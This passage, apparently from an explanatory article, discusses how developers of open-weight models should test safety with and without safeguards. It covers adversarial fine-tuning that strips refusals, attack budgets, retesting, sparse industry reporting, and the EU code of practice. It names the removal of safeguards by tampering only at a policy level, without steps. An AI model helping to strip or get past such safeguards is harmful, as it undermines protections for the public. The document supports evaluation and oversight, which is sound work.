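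A developer needs test results for the model both with its safeguards intact and with them stripped. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) observes that companies and outside evaluators often test a model either before or after adding safeguards, but rarely both. Testing only the intact model can make a dangerous model look harmless, while testing only the stripped model doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

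The case could also rest on controls outside the weights, with the developer hosting the model and treating its refusals as one of several safeguards. For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues suggest staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. But staged release only postpones the problem, because once the weights are public, the model's abilities must still be acceptable with its refusals removed.

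If no attack succeeds, the developer can claim only that removing the safeguard takes more than the largest budget tested, for the kinds of attacker tested. This could support a release if that budget were far larger than likely attackers could manage, though later attacks may need less. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report this uncertainty.

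A result can also go out of date before release. The same framework calls for new tests after any material change to the training data, the later training, the architecture, the model's tools or the form of release. Even the order of the training data may matter. Rosati and colleagues found that a small language model tended to relearn a task faster if it was first trained on the task later, even with the same amount of training on it. Discovering an attack that needs fewer resources should be another reason to retest. If the model is already public, however, the new result would mainly inform the decision about the next model.

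### Who asks for these tests

Few developers of leading open-weight models have published tests of this kind. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence of comprehensive testing, and noted that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous abilities for its Llama models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that most technical reports for leading open-weight models left out tampering. They knew of only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

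Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing weights, and auditors need full access to a model's weights and internal states. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which had published the weights of GLM-5.3 a few months before, so a major open-weight developer has endorsed the principle. But the framework recommends setting risk thresholds through "holistic judgment", which leaves developers much discretion. Unless a company commits in advance to a budget and a pass mark, it could satisfy the principle with one short fine-tuning run.

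Vague wording is common in companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, and phrases such as "may consider" applied to decisions as serious as pausing development. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

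In the EU, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose models, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. If they find the risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess the model. They also recognise the importance of continuing to check whether the safeguards work. A company that publishes weights can't do any of this properly without testing the model against tampering, because people will start modifying it as soon as they have it.

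According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of safeguards include phased access, which starts with registered API users and widens if monitoring goes well. Phased access can reveal how people use a model and which prompts get past its refusals, but not whether the safeguards would survive direct changes to the weights, because API users don't have the weights.
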